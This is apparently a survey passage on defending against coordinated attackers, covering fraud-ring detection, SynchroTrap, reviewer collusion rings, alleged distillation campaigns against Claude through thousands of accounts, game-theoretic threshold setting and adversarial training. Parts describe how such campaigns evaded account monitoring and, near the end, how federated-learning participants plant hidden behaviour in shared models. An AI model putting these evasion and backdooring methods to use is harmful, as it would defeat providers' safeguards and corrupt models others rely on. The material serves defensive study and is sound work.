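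The links can mislead in the same way. Suppose that one in 1,000 pairs of accounts that a shop compares belongs to a fraud ring. Such a pair has a 50% chance of sharing a device, and independently the same chance of sharing a card and of sharing an address, while 1% of honest pairs share each of these. If the shop treats the three links as independent for honest pairs too, it will conclude that a pair with all three is 99% likely to be fraudulent. But if the honest 1% are couples who live together and share all three, the true figure is 1.2%, because a couple's three links have a single cause and should count as one piece of evidence.

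### A second threshold for groups

A defender can keep its item threshold and add a group threshold, which flags linked accounts together when their combined evidence is strong enough. Suppose the item threshold is 2, and the filter also flags any group of $n$ accounts with an average score of at least $3.09/\sqrt{n}$. If scores are independent, 0.1% of honest groups reach that level. It takes ten of B's items to trigger the group threshold.

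The group threshold does not help against a lone attacker, or against A and B while they share nothing. But if they start trading old customer accounts to pool their budgets, those accounts may link them.

B's simplest response is to use smaller groups. It could divide 100 accounts into twelve groups of at most nine, each with its own device and cards. If a set of equipment costs 50 and each account earns 10, a group of nine still makes a profit of 40. A group of five only breaks even, so the defender has to catch groups as small as six to make the scheme unprofitable. To do this, the defender must lower the group threshold to about $2.44/\sqrt{n}$. At that threshold, it flags 0.7% of honest groups if the scores within each group are independent, and about 6% of honest groups of six if those scores have a correlation of 0.3.

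B could also keep one large group but weaken its links, for example by having the accounts act hours apart. To catch such a group, the defender has to accept weaker links as evidence, and a larger number of honest people will then appear to be connected.

### SynchroTrap

*Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, a system that looked for groups of coordinated accounts at Facebook and Instagram. In one example, 450 accounts promoting diet pills uploaded photos over a week from a small set of internet addresses, switching between them. The uploads of 450 ordinary accounts were far more scattered in time and origin. Cao and colleagues suggest that attackers act together partly because machines cost money and partly because customers order a certain number of likes or followers by a deadline.

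SynchroTrap counts two accounts' actions as a match if they involve the same internet address or the same target and occur within a set time of each other, such as an hour. The similarity of two accounts is the number of matches divided by their total number of actions, counting each matched pair as one action. If two accounts each upload ten photos from the same address and eight of them match, their similarity is 8/12, or 0.67. The system joins similar accounts into clusters and marks a cluster as malicious if it has more than a set number of members. An account needs to resemble only one member to join, which helps catch loosely connected attackers but can also draw in an honest account.

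In one month, SynchroTrap found more than two million malicious accounts in 1,156 campaigns. Security specialists checked a random sample and judged more than 99% of the accounts to be malicious. The system found unusually many accounts that month, since the average over the whole deployment was about 274,000 a week. It made few false accusations, but the check did not measure how many malicious accounts it missed.

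The length of the matching window largely determines how often honest users match by chance. If two people each visit the same page once on the same day, at random times, their visits will be within an hour of each other about 8% of the time, but within a minute only 0.14% of the time. *A Synchronized Action Framework for Responsible Detection of Coordination on Social Media* (2021) therefore recommends a small window. It also uses combinations, such as a hashtag and a web link in the same tweet, which honest users presumably share less often than a popular hashtag alone.

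Attackers can evade a short window more easily, but doing so slows them down. If fake accounts had to stay at least an hour apart to avoid every match, only about 24 of them could follow the same person in a day, even if the attacker owned a million. Cao and colleagues likewise conclude that SynchroTrap limits the rate of malicious actions regardless of how many accounts an attacker controls. But SynchroTrap was slow, taking about 15 hours to combine a week's data on 200 machines. *The Art of Social Bots* (2019), a review, points out that it did not detect attacks in real time.

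### Strangers who trade good reviews

SynchroTrap takes the groups as given. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) models how a group forms and how large it becomes when detection depends on its size. Large computer science conferences let reviewers bid for the papers they want to review, and many reviewers have also submitted papers. On public social platforms, strangers now offer to bid on each other's papers and give each other high scores.

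Let $b$ be the value of an inflated review to the paper's author, $c_e$ the effort of writing a convincing one, $d$ the probability that the conference detects it, and $S$ the sanction. If both partners inflate, each gains $b - c_e - dS$. A partner who writes an honest review instead avoids $c_e + dS$ and still receives $b$ from the other. With only one conference, an honest review is always the better choice, however large $b$ is. Both partners can foresee this, so they have no reason to recruit each other.

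The arrangement can last because there is another deadline a few months later. Authors see the reviews of their own papers, and the recruitment groups remember who kept their promises. Let $\delta$ be how much the next round matters compared with this one, including the chance that the partnership survives until then. If a bid costs $c_b$ and leads to the desired assignment with probability $\rho$, collusion can last as long as

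$$d \le \frac{1}{S}\left(\delta b - c_e - \frac{c_b}{\rho}\right).$$

Finding a partner is risky too, because the person who answers may be collecting evidence. In the model's default case, the loss from exposure is three times the gain from an inflated review, and it makes sense for an attacker to tell a stranger which paper is theirs only if the stranger is at least 57% likely to be genuine.

For an average reviewer, the formula predicts that collusion will break down once the detection probability exceeds 0.113. In a simulation of 20,000 reviewers with different payoffs and degrees of patience, it broke down at a nominal detection probability of 0.079. The threshold was lower in the simulation because more colluders compete for the same reviewing slots, which makes each bid less likely to succeed, and because a larger network of colluders is easier to detect. The formula leaves out both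 effects because it treats each pair as if nobody else were colluding.

Xing and Brian tested this explanation by making all the reviewers identical, which should have eliminated the gap if it came from differences between reviewers. The gap widened instead, with the breakdown at 0.060, because identical reviewers all collude at once and crowd each other as much as possible.

The colluders therefore harm each other much as independent attackers do when a filter tightens in response to attacks. A detector that falls short of 0.113 may still be good enough, though the exact numbers depend on assumptions such as a sanction worth five times an inflated review.

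### The best size for a ring

In the same model, a reviewer can have $m$ partners at once. Each partner adds a benefit, but also makes every inflated review in the ring easier to detect, with

$$d(m) = d_0 + \beta m.$$

The expected sanctions therefore contain a term that grows with $m^2$, and at some point another partner costs more than it brings in.

Xing and Brian report that the best number of partners rises from 4.6 to 8.6 as the effort of writing a review falls. At the high end, a handwritten review costs 40% of what the recipient gains. At the low end, the paper's own authors draft the review and the effort is zero. Together with the assumed sanction, these figures imply that each extra partner raises the chance of detection by one percentage point. Per successful assignment and in units of $b$, the payoff from $m$ partners is then about

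$$0.46\,m - 0.05\,m^2$$

for handwritten reviews, which is highest at $m = 4.6$. Removing the effort adds 0.40 to the benefit of each partner but leaves the detection term unchanged, so the payoff becomes $0.86\,m - 0.05\,m^2$ and the best number is 8.6. AI writing tools fall in between, with an assumed effort of 8%.

In practice, the best number of partners might not change, because a reviewer in the model handles at most five papers, and even with handwritten reviews, five partners are slightly better than four. Xing and Brian also simulated a conference with 6,000 papers and 9,000 reviewers, where a colluding pair raised its chance of acceptance from 25.0% to 28.2%. The gain was largest in rings of four, at 4.8 percentage points. Each paper gets three reviews, so the other three members of a ring of four could write all of them.

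Larger rings are also probably not always easier to detect. One standard detector looks for pairs of reviewers who bid on each other's papers. A ring of three can evade it by having each member bid on the next one's paper. Xing and Brian measure detectors by their F1 score, which combines the share of flagged reviewers who are guilty with the share of guilty reviewers who are flagged, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. This detector's score fell from 0.156 against pairs to 0.032 against rings of three.

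Searching for loops of up to three reviewers raised it to 0.248, but extending the search to four lowered it to 0.144. Honest reviewers form such loops by chance, and the share in at least one rises from 6.8% for loops of two to 18% for loops of up to four. These reviewers can look coordinated, as families who share a device can, which makes the longer search less useful.

Assigning reviewers partly at random may work better, because when a colluder isn't assigned a partner's paper, the partner can't easily tell whether the colluder was unlucky or never bid. Against the most sophisticated strategy, randomisation cut the success rate of collusive bids from 67% to 31%. Without randomisation, partners could safely end the arrangement after three to five missed assignments in a row. With it, they would have to tolerate seven to avoid ending too many partnerships in which both were still bidding,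 but tolerating more than five would let a partner profit by no longer bidding. All of these results come from simulations, since conferences don't publish their bidding data.

### Copying AI models through thousands of accounts

AI companies have recently reported large groups of accounts used to copy their models through distillation, which means training a less capable model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies often distill their own models, but Anthropic prohibits competitors from distilling its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

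| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Evidence linking the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods, coordinated timing, and request data traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request data matching the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request data, shared infrastructure, and timing that fitted the company's product plans |

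A fourth accusation followed in June. According to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), Anthropic told two US senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 26 exchanges per account per day, which would not be unusual for a working programmer. A per-account usage limit low enough to catch the campaign would also have stopped many ordinary customers.

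A single request may not look suspicious on its own. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. It becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. MiniMax's accounts also reacted together when Anthropic released a new model during their campaign, redirecting nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours.

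The campaigns used both kinds of evasion open to B. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types and reached the model by different routes, which made the accounts harder to recognise as a group. Resellers also supplied access through large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. A group threshold applied to such a network would also flag those customers. Anthropic has built tools to find coordinated accounts but gives no false-alarm rate for them, so their accuracy can't be compared with SynchroTrap's.

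In September, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made broader accusations. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names the same four companies and two more, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that since at least late 2024 the six have extracted billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They also describe automatic switching to another route when a provider blocks one, and teams of developers sharing premium subscriptions.

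Some of the agencies' dates are inconsistent. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, and R1 came out at the start of that year.

### Whether the companies worked together

The evidence of coordination within each campaign is fairly strong, but it comes from Anthropic, a competitor of the accused companies, which describes the account records without publishing them. There is no comparable evidence that the companies coordinated with each other. Anthropic writes that the first three campaigns followed "a similar playbook", but it attributes each one to a separate company and does not claim that the companies shared data or plans. Rivals who want the same thing and face the same restrictions could easily arrive at similar methods independently. If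 they bought access from the same resellers, their accounts would also be linked without any agreement.

The agencies believe that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) stresses that awareness does not mean the government directed the campaigns. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* says that leaders in Beijing tacitly encourage the practice but do not direct it. Neither awareness nor tacit encouragement would mean that the six companies planned their campaigns jointly.

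China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations the next day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who described distillation as a neutral, common technique. The spokesperson also said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, accused the United States of double standards, and threatened countermeasures if it acted against Chinese companies. As Xinhua reports it, the reply defends distillation in general but does not address the alleged fraudulent accounts. The Next Web reports that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

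Providers may need to combine their evidence even when the companies have no agreement with each other, because a single campaign can spread its accounts across several providers. If B places nine accounts with each of three providers, no provider sees the ten needed to trigger its group threshold, although together they would see 27. The NSA, CISA and FBI therefore recommend comparing activity across model providers, cloud platforms and resellers. This comparison would also combine the records of honest offices that use several providers, so the group threshold would have to allow for similarities in those records.

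The agencies also advise providers to subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers, which makes false alarms harder to correct. A customer whose payment a shop refuses can complain, and the shop then learns that its threshold may be too strict. An office that a provider mistakes for a copying ring would get worse answers, and neither side might ever discover the mistake.

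## Computing thresholds and training classifiers against several attackers

A defender who commits to a threshold has to predict how the attackers will respond to it and to each other. The solution is a Stackelberg–Nash equilibrium, in which the defender commits to the best classifier, given that the attackers will then reach a Nash equilibrium among themselves. In principle, the defender can find it by trying out candidates:

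1. Pick a candidate, such as a threshold of 0.5.
2. Hold it fixed and find the attackers' Nash equilibrium.
3. Add up the losses from false alarms and successful attacks in that equilibrium.
4. Repeat for the other candidates and keep the one with the smallest loss.

An invented example adapts the earlier one in which attackers choose how many payments to send and a threshold of $t$ lets through a share $t$ of them. The costs and the honest traffic are the same, but this time the defender commits to $t$ in advance, and two attackers work through the same list of stolen cards. The more they attempt in total, the fewer good cards remain, so a unit that gets through is worth only $1 - Q$, where $Q$ is their total volume. Attacker $i$, who sends $q_i$ at a cost of 0.2 per unit, earns

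$$q_i\,\big(t\,(1-Q) - 0.2\big).$$

| Threshold | Volume, two independent attackers | Defender's loss | Volume, same two as a group | Defender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.320 | 0 | 0.320 |
| 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.311 | 0.20 | 0.289 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.325 | 0.30 | 0.275 |
| 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.398 | 0.37 | 0.306 |
| 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.533 | 0.40 | 0.400 |

The best threshold is one third if the attackers are independent and one half if they coordinate. Against three independent attackers it is 0.25. Against four or more it is 0.2, and at that threshold nobody attacks.

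A computer can often find the attackers' equilibrium by letting them take turns choosing their best responses. With two attackers and a threshold of 0.5, the first starts by sending 0.3, its best choice if it were alone. The second responds with 0.15, the first changes to 0.225, the second changes to 0.1875, and both approach 0.2. If the attackers all adjust at once, they may never settle. For example, four attackers who start at zero each send 0.3, then nothing, then 0.3 again, and so on indefinitely.

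### When the attackers have several equilibria

Step 3 assumes each candidate leads to one loss, but the attackers may have more than one equilibrium. Suppose attackers A and B pay through the same new payment app. If only one is active, such payments look unusual, and that attacker can lower its score only to 2. If both are active, the app looks popular and both can reach a score of 1. An attack costs 1 to prepare. A successful attack earns A 10 or B 15, and the defender loses the same amount.

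| Threshold | Attackers' equilibrium | Defender's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody attacks | 15.87 |
| 2 | Nobody attacks | 2.28 |
| 2 | Both attack | 27.28 |
| No filter | Both attack | 25 |

At a threshold of 2, neither attacker wants to attack alone and neither wants to stop if the other is attacking. (There is also an equilibrium in which each attacks occasionally at random, but it raises the defender's loss only to 2.45.) An optimistic defender assumes that the attackers will choose the equilibrium it prefers, so it picks a threshold of 2. A defender who prepares for the worst equilibrium picks 1. If $x$ stands for the attackers' choices and $NE(t)$ for the set of their equilibria at threshold $t$, the two defenders solve

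$$\min_t\; \min_{x \in NE(t)} L(t, x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_t\; \max_{x \in NE(t)} L(t, x).$$

The optimistic assumption that followers settle on the outcome the leader prefers is easier to defend when there is only one attacker. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) points out that a single follower with several best choices is indifferent between them, so it may as well choose the one the leader prefers. With several followers, the leader's preferred equilibrium may be worse for all of them. This is true of A and B, who earn nothing if neither attacks but 9 and 14 respectively if both do. They can reach the harmful equilibrium without pooling budgets or trusting each other, because once each expects the other to attack, neither has a reason to back out. A single message might be enough to create that expectation, but even without one, A expects to gain by attacking if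 it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that B will.

Preparing for the worst can also be a mistake. If the attackers cannot communicate and the chance that both attack is below about 54%, a threshold of 2 gives the smaller average loss. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) proved in *Coordinating Followers to Reach Better Equilibria* that if the followers reach one of their equilibria at random, optimism and pessimism can both be arbitrarily worse than the best strategy. Their proof uses a leader with three strategies, each of which gives the followers three equally likely equilibria. With one choice of numbers, the leader's payoffs are as follows:

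| Leader's strategy | Payoffs in the three equilibria | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30, 0, −30 | 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 29, 29, −1 | 19 |

An optimist picks strategy 1 for the chance of 30, and a pessimist picks strategy 2 to avoid losing 1. Both strategies average 0, while strategy 3 averages 19. But the leader needs to know how likely each equilibrium is to find strategy 3, and a fraud team will rarely have enough data to estimate that.

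### A classifier for people who affect each other

*Strategic Classification with Externalities* (Hossain, Micha and colleagues, 2024) identifies conditions under which the attackers have only one equilibrium, so the defender doesn't have to choose between optimism and pessimism about which one they will reach. The attackers in its examples are university and loan applicants. If one student falsely claims to be top of the class, the university may not notice, but if many do, it may audit them all.

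In the model, each person has true features, such as grades, and reports possibly altered features $r_i$. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to produce a score $f(r_i)$. Unlike a suspicion score, a higher score is better for the person. Person $i$'s payoff is

$$g_i\,f(r_i) - c_i - \sum_{j \neq i} h_{ij},$$

where $g_i$ is the value of each point of score to that person, $c_i$ is the cost of altering the features, and $h_{ij}$ is the harm that person $j$ causes person $i$. The harm depends on both people's true and reported features. Hossain and colleagues define the best classifier as the one with the smallest average loss when people reach the worst of their equilibria, so they start from the pessimistic view.

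They then assume that externalities are symmetric, so that $j$ harms $i$ exactly as much as $i$ harms $j$. As in the example with a reactive filter, the game then has a potential, which is the sum of everyone's gains, minus the sum of everyone's costs, minus the harm within each pair, counted once. Whenever someone switches to a better report, the potential rises by as much as that person's payoff, so taking turns leads to an equilibrium. The game between the two attackers who share a list of cards also has such a potential, because each loses $t\,q_i q_j$ because of the other.

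For the equilibrium to be unique, the potential should also have a single peak. Hossain and colleagues guarantee this by also requiring that the cost of altering features grow with the square of the distance, and that the total harm each person suffers be a smooth, convex function of everyone's alterations, which means that its graph never curves downwards. It is enough, however, for the sum of all the costs and the harm within each pair, counted once, to be smooth and strictly convex. The card example meets only this weaker condition.

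In one of their examples, the risk of detection grows when others alter the same feature. For two people and one feature, if person $i$ alters it by $a_i$, the cost is $\alpha a_i^2$ and the harm each causes the other is $\beta a_1^2 a_2^2$. Hossain and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is unique if $\beta < \alpha$. Suppose that $\alpha$ is 1, each unit of alteration is worth 2.5, and nobody can alter the feature by more than 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, both people alter it by about 0.89. With $\beta = 4$, there are three equilibria, so the defender again doesn't know which loss to expect. Both people can alter the feature by about 0.56, or either one can alter it by 1 and the other by 0.25.

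Another example models congestion, where people harm each other by reporting similar features. The paper says the equilibrium is unique when $\beta < \alpha/\sqrt{2}$, but this limit is too high for very small groups. With two people who have the same true features, several equilibria can exist once $\beta$ exceeds $\alpha/2$.

A unique equilibrium also makes it possible to learn a classifier from data. Each training example is a whole round, such as one year's applicants, and the number of people can vary between rounds. Hossain and colleagues show that when the classifier changes slightly, the equilibrium moves by at most a proportional amount. They use this to prove that, given enough rounds, the linear classifier with the smallest loss on the training data will very probably do almost as well on new rounds as the best linear classifier. The number of rounds needed grows with the number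 of features and the equilibrium's sensitivity to the classifier. The proof does not provide a fast way to find the classifier with the smallest training loss, because that loss can have many local optima.

They tested the approach on artificial data with two classes. In each training step, the program drew a group of people, computed their equilibrium under the current classifier and then adjusted the classifier to reduce its loss. Across 15 random datasets, the loss on new data fell along with the training loss. A classifier trained on truthful reports did poorly in nearly all settings once people altered their features, though the gap narrowed when alterations were more costly or harmful and when the groups were larger. This comparison shows the benefit of expecting manipulation but does not isolate the benefit of modelling how people affect each other.

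### How well the assumptions fit fraudsters

Several of these assumptions fit students better than thieves. In the model, every extra point of score is worth the same, but a thief benefits from making a payment look less suspicious only if it then passes the filter. A small change in the threshold can therefore make an attacker change its behaviour abruptly, and the proof that the equilibrium moves gradually no longer applies.

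Attackers' effects on each other are also unlikely to be symmetric. In the shop with 100 daily reviews, an attacker who sends 180 decoys provides a lot of cover for a rival with 20 payments, who provides much less in return. Nor can these effects be separated into pairs of attackers, since the chance of review depends on the total number of flagged payments. The shop's attackers also had more than one equilibrium, so a unique one can't be assumed.

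The model assumes that the defender knows the cost of every alteration and the harm each person causes the others. Hossain and colleagues describe how to learn these from experience as an open problem. A shop might estimate the price of a stolen card from underground markets, but would find it much harder to estimate how one gang's activity affects another's profits.

The training data may be an even bigger obstacle, because the method starts from people's true features and calculates how they would change them. A university could verify some past applicants' grades, but a shop sees thieves' payments only after the thieves have disguised them. The shop would have to guess what each payment looked like before it was disguised, or find attacks by people who made no effort to hide.

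The attackers' ignorance of each other is less of a problem. Hossain and colleagues prove that if each attacker is slightly wrong about the others' true features, none will expect to gain much by leaving the full-information equilibrium. The expected gain is at most proportional to the size of the error.

### Following the slope

A defender can try every threshold on a scale from 0 to 99, but a neural network has far too many weights for that. Programs that train networks instead calculate the slope of the loss, meaning how fast it changes as each weight changes, and take many small steps downhill. With strategic attackers, the slope has two parts:

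$$\frac{dL}{dt} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial t} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial x}\cdot\frac{dx^*}{dt}.$$

The first term is the direct effect of changing the classifier while the attacks $x$ stay the same. The second term is the effect of the resulting change in the attackers' equilibrium $x^*$.

In the card example with two independent attackers, the direct effect at a threshold of 0.5 is −0.10, so a defender that looked only at current attacks would raise the threshold. But each attacker increases its volume by 0.27 per unit of threshold, which adds 0.27 to the slope. The true slope is +0.17, so the defender should lower the threshold. A defender that kept retraining on the latest attacks and ignored the attackers' response would end up at a threshold of about 0.57 and lose 0.339, compared with 0.311 at the best threshold.

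The difficult part is calculating $dx^*/dt$, because each attacker responds to the others as well as to the defender. At an equilibrium, every attacker's choice satisfies a condition for being its best response. Wang and colleagues differentiate all these conditions together, which produces a system of linear equations that a computer can solve. For the two attackers with the shared list, the conditions are

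$$t\,(1 - 2q_1 - q_2) = 0.2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad t\,(1 - q_1 - 2q_2) = 0.2,$$

and differentiating them at $t = 0.5$ gives the rate of 0.27 for both.

Wang and colleagues' method can also handle several equilibria, given a procedure that picks one, possibly at random, in the way the followers would. The program samples an equilibrium, calculates the slope there, and averages over many samples as it takes its steps. This average is correct if the sampled equilibrium moves smoothly and its probability stays the same when the leader makes a small change. Otherwise, the calculation must also include how the leader's choice changes the probability of each equilibrium, which requires solving a partial differential equation. In their experiments, they used the simpler calculation throughout, hypothesizing that it is a good approximation even when the conditions fail.

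They tested it on three problems. In the first, a leader pays subsidies to three players to influence their actions. In the second, a coordinator reimburses five independent defenders who guard overlapping sets of targets. In the third, an insurer sets prices for ten customers whose computer security affects each other's risk. The method found better strategies than the alternatives in all three and finished in about an hour. A standard approach, which writes the followers' best responses as constraints in one large optimisation problem, failed to produce a solution within a day. The subsidy problem alone requires choosing 3,000 numbers. None of the tests involved a classifier, and the followers were not attackers, so the results show that the calculation is feasible but not how well it would train a filter.

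Following the slope can also lead to the wrong threshold. In the original example with A and B, whose cut-offs are 2 and 1, the loss jumps at each cut-off. Everywhere else, the slope reflects only false alarms, so a program following it would keep raising the threshold regardless of the jumps. If the attackers' scores scatter slightly, as in the earlier variation, the loss is smooth but has two low points, at thresholds of about 0.87 and 1.82. The second is lower, but a program that starts at 0.5 stops at the first.

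*Finding a Multiple Follower Stackelberg Equilibrium* (2025) presents a newer method that needs only first derivatives. It looks for a point where the slope of the leader's loss is almost zero and no follower can gain more than a tiny amount by changing its choice. Both low points would pass this test. The method also assumes that the followers' game is strongly monotone, which rules out multiple equilibria. For a single threshold, trying every candidate is safer than either method. For a large network, the defender can at least run either one from several starting points and compare the results.

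### Training against several attackers

Researchers have also trained classifiers against more than one simulated attacker, but most of these attackers have no effect on each other. Zhou and colleagues describe a nested game that Zhou and Kantarcioglu published in 2016. Some of its attackers change their data aggressively and others mildly, and some alter harmless items as well as malicious ones. At the lower level, the defender trains a separate classifier against each type of attacker. At the upper level, the defender treats these classifiers as its possible moves in a Bayesian Stackelberg game and calculates how often to use each one, so an attacker can't be sure which classifier will examine its next item.

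Zhou and Kantarcioglu reported a more reliable defence on both artificial and real data. But their game assumes independent attackers, so it tests the defence against a mixture of attack types, and the results would be the same if each attacker were the only one.

*Mixed Bayesian Stackelberg Strategies for Robust Adversarial Classifiers* (Quadri, 2024) applies a similar idea to neural networks that classify the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The defender chooses at random between an ordinary network and a copy retrained on altered images. It faces either a weak or a strong attacker, and knows only how likely each is. Both attackers use projected gradient descent, a standard method that alters an image in small steps until the network makes mistakes. Each attacker can aim to cause errors on altered images alone or on both altered and unaltered images. Quadri calculated the best mixture of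 the two networks with the DOBSS formulation and repeated the test with four network designs.

For one of them, VGG13, the results were as follows.

| Network | Unaltered images | Weak attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.24% | 53.41% | 14.38% |
| Retrained | About 17–18% | 63% | 46.92% |

The random mixture's accuracy was between 38.05% and 43.81%, depending on the probabilities of the two attackers. Quadri concludes that this is better than the ordinary network under the strong attack and better than the retrained network on unaltered images. That is true, but it compares the mixture with each network at its worst. If every image were altered, always using the retrained network would give an accuracy of at least 47%. If half were altered, always using the ordinary network would give about 54% against the strong attacker and 74% against the weak one. It isn't clear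 from these figures when the defender would want the mixture.

The retrained networks are also unusually inaccurate. The four designs classified between about 10% and 35% of unaltered images correctly, and guessing would give 10%. Quadri cites earlier work in which a robust network reached 89% on the same images, compared with 96% for an ordinary one. Mixing in a better retrained network could produce quite different results.

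The paper also labels attack strength, $k$, inconsistently. Its tables pair strengths 1 and 3, and 5 and 7. But in those tables an attack of strength 5 does less damage than one of strength 3 to all four networks, and the text gives the same accuracies with labels 3 and 5 exchanged. The pairs were therefore probably 1 and 5, and 3 and 7.

As in the nested game, Quadri's attackers are types drawn from a probability distribution, and only one is present at a time, so neither can use up the other's opportunities, provide cover or share what it has learned. Quadri's doctoral thesis, *Adversarial training for machine learning classifiers against multiple adversaries* (2025), includes the same approach. A different training method in the thesis raised accuracy under attack from 64.72% to 66.18% after one pass through the data, but that result is for a single attacker. Hou and Liu's 2026 experiments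 likewise vary the strength of the attack without letting attackers interact.

Among these training experiments, only the artificial-data test by Hossain and colleagues lets simulated people respond to each other while the classifier learns. A comparable test for a fraud filter could train two copies on the same attacks, one that takes the externalities into account and one that treats the attackers as independent. Measuring both copies' losses when the attackers do interact would show whether the extra modelling is worth the effort, which testing on a mixture of independent attacks can't show.

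### Independent attackers who corrupt the same model

Attackers can also affect each other before the classifier is in use, by poisoning its training. This is a particular concern in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model on their own data and send in only their changes. Several participants may try to plant hidden behaviour in the model for different purposes, without knowing about each other.

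Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Infighting in the Dark*, found that independent poisoners using earlier methods interfere with each other, and often only one succeeds, but that this interference can be avoided. A defender therefore can't rely on independent poisoners to stop each other. Even when they interfere, the strongest may still succeed, and a defence that removes only that attacker could let another succeed.
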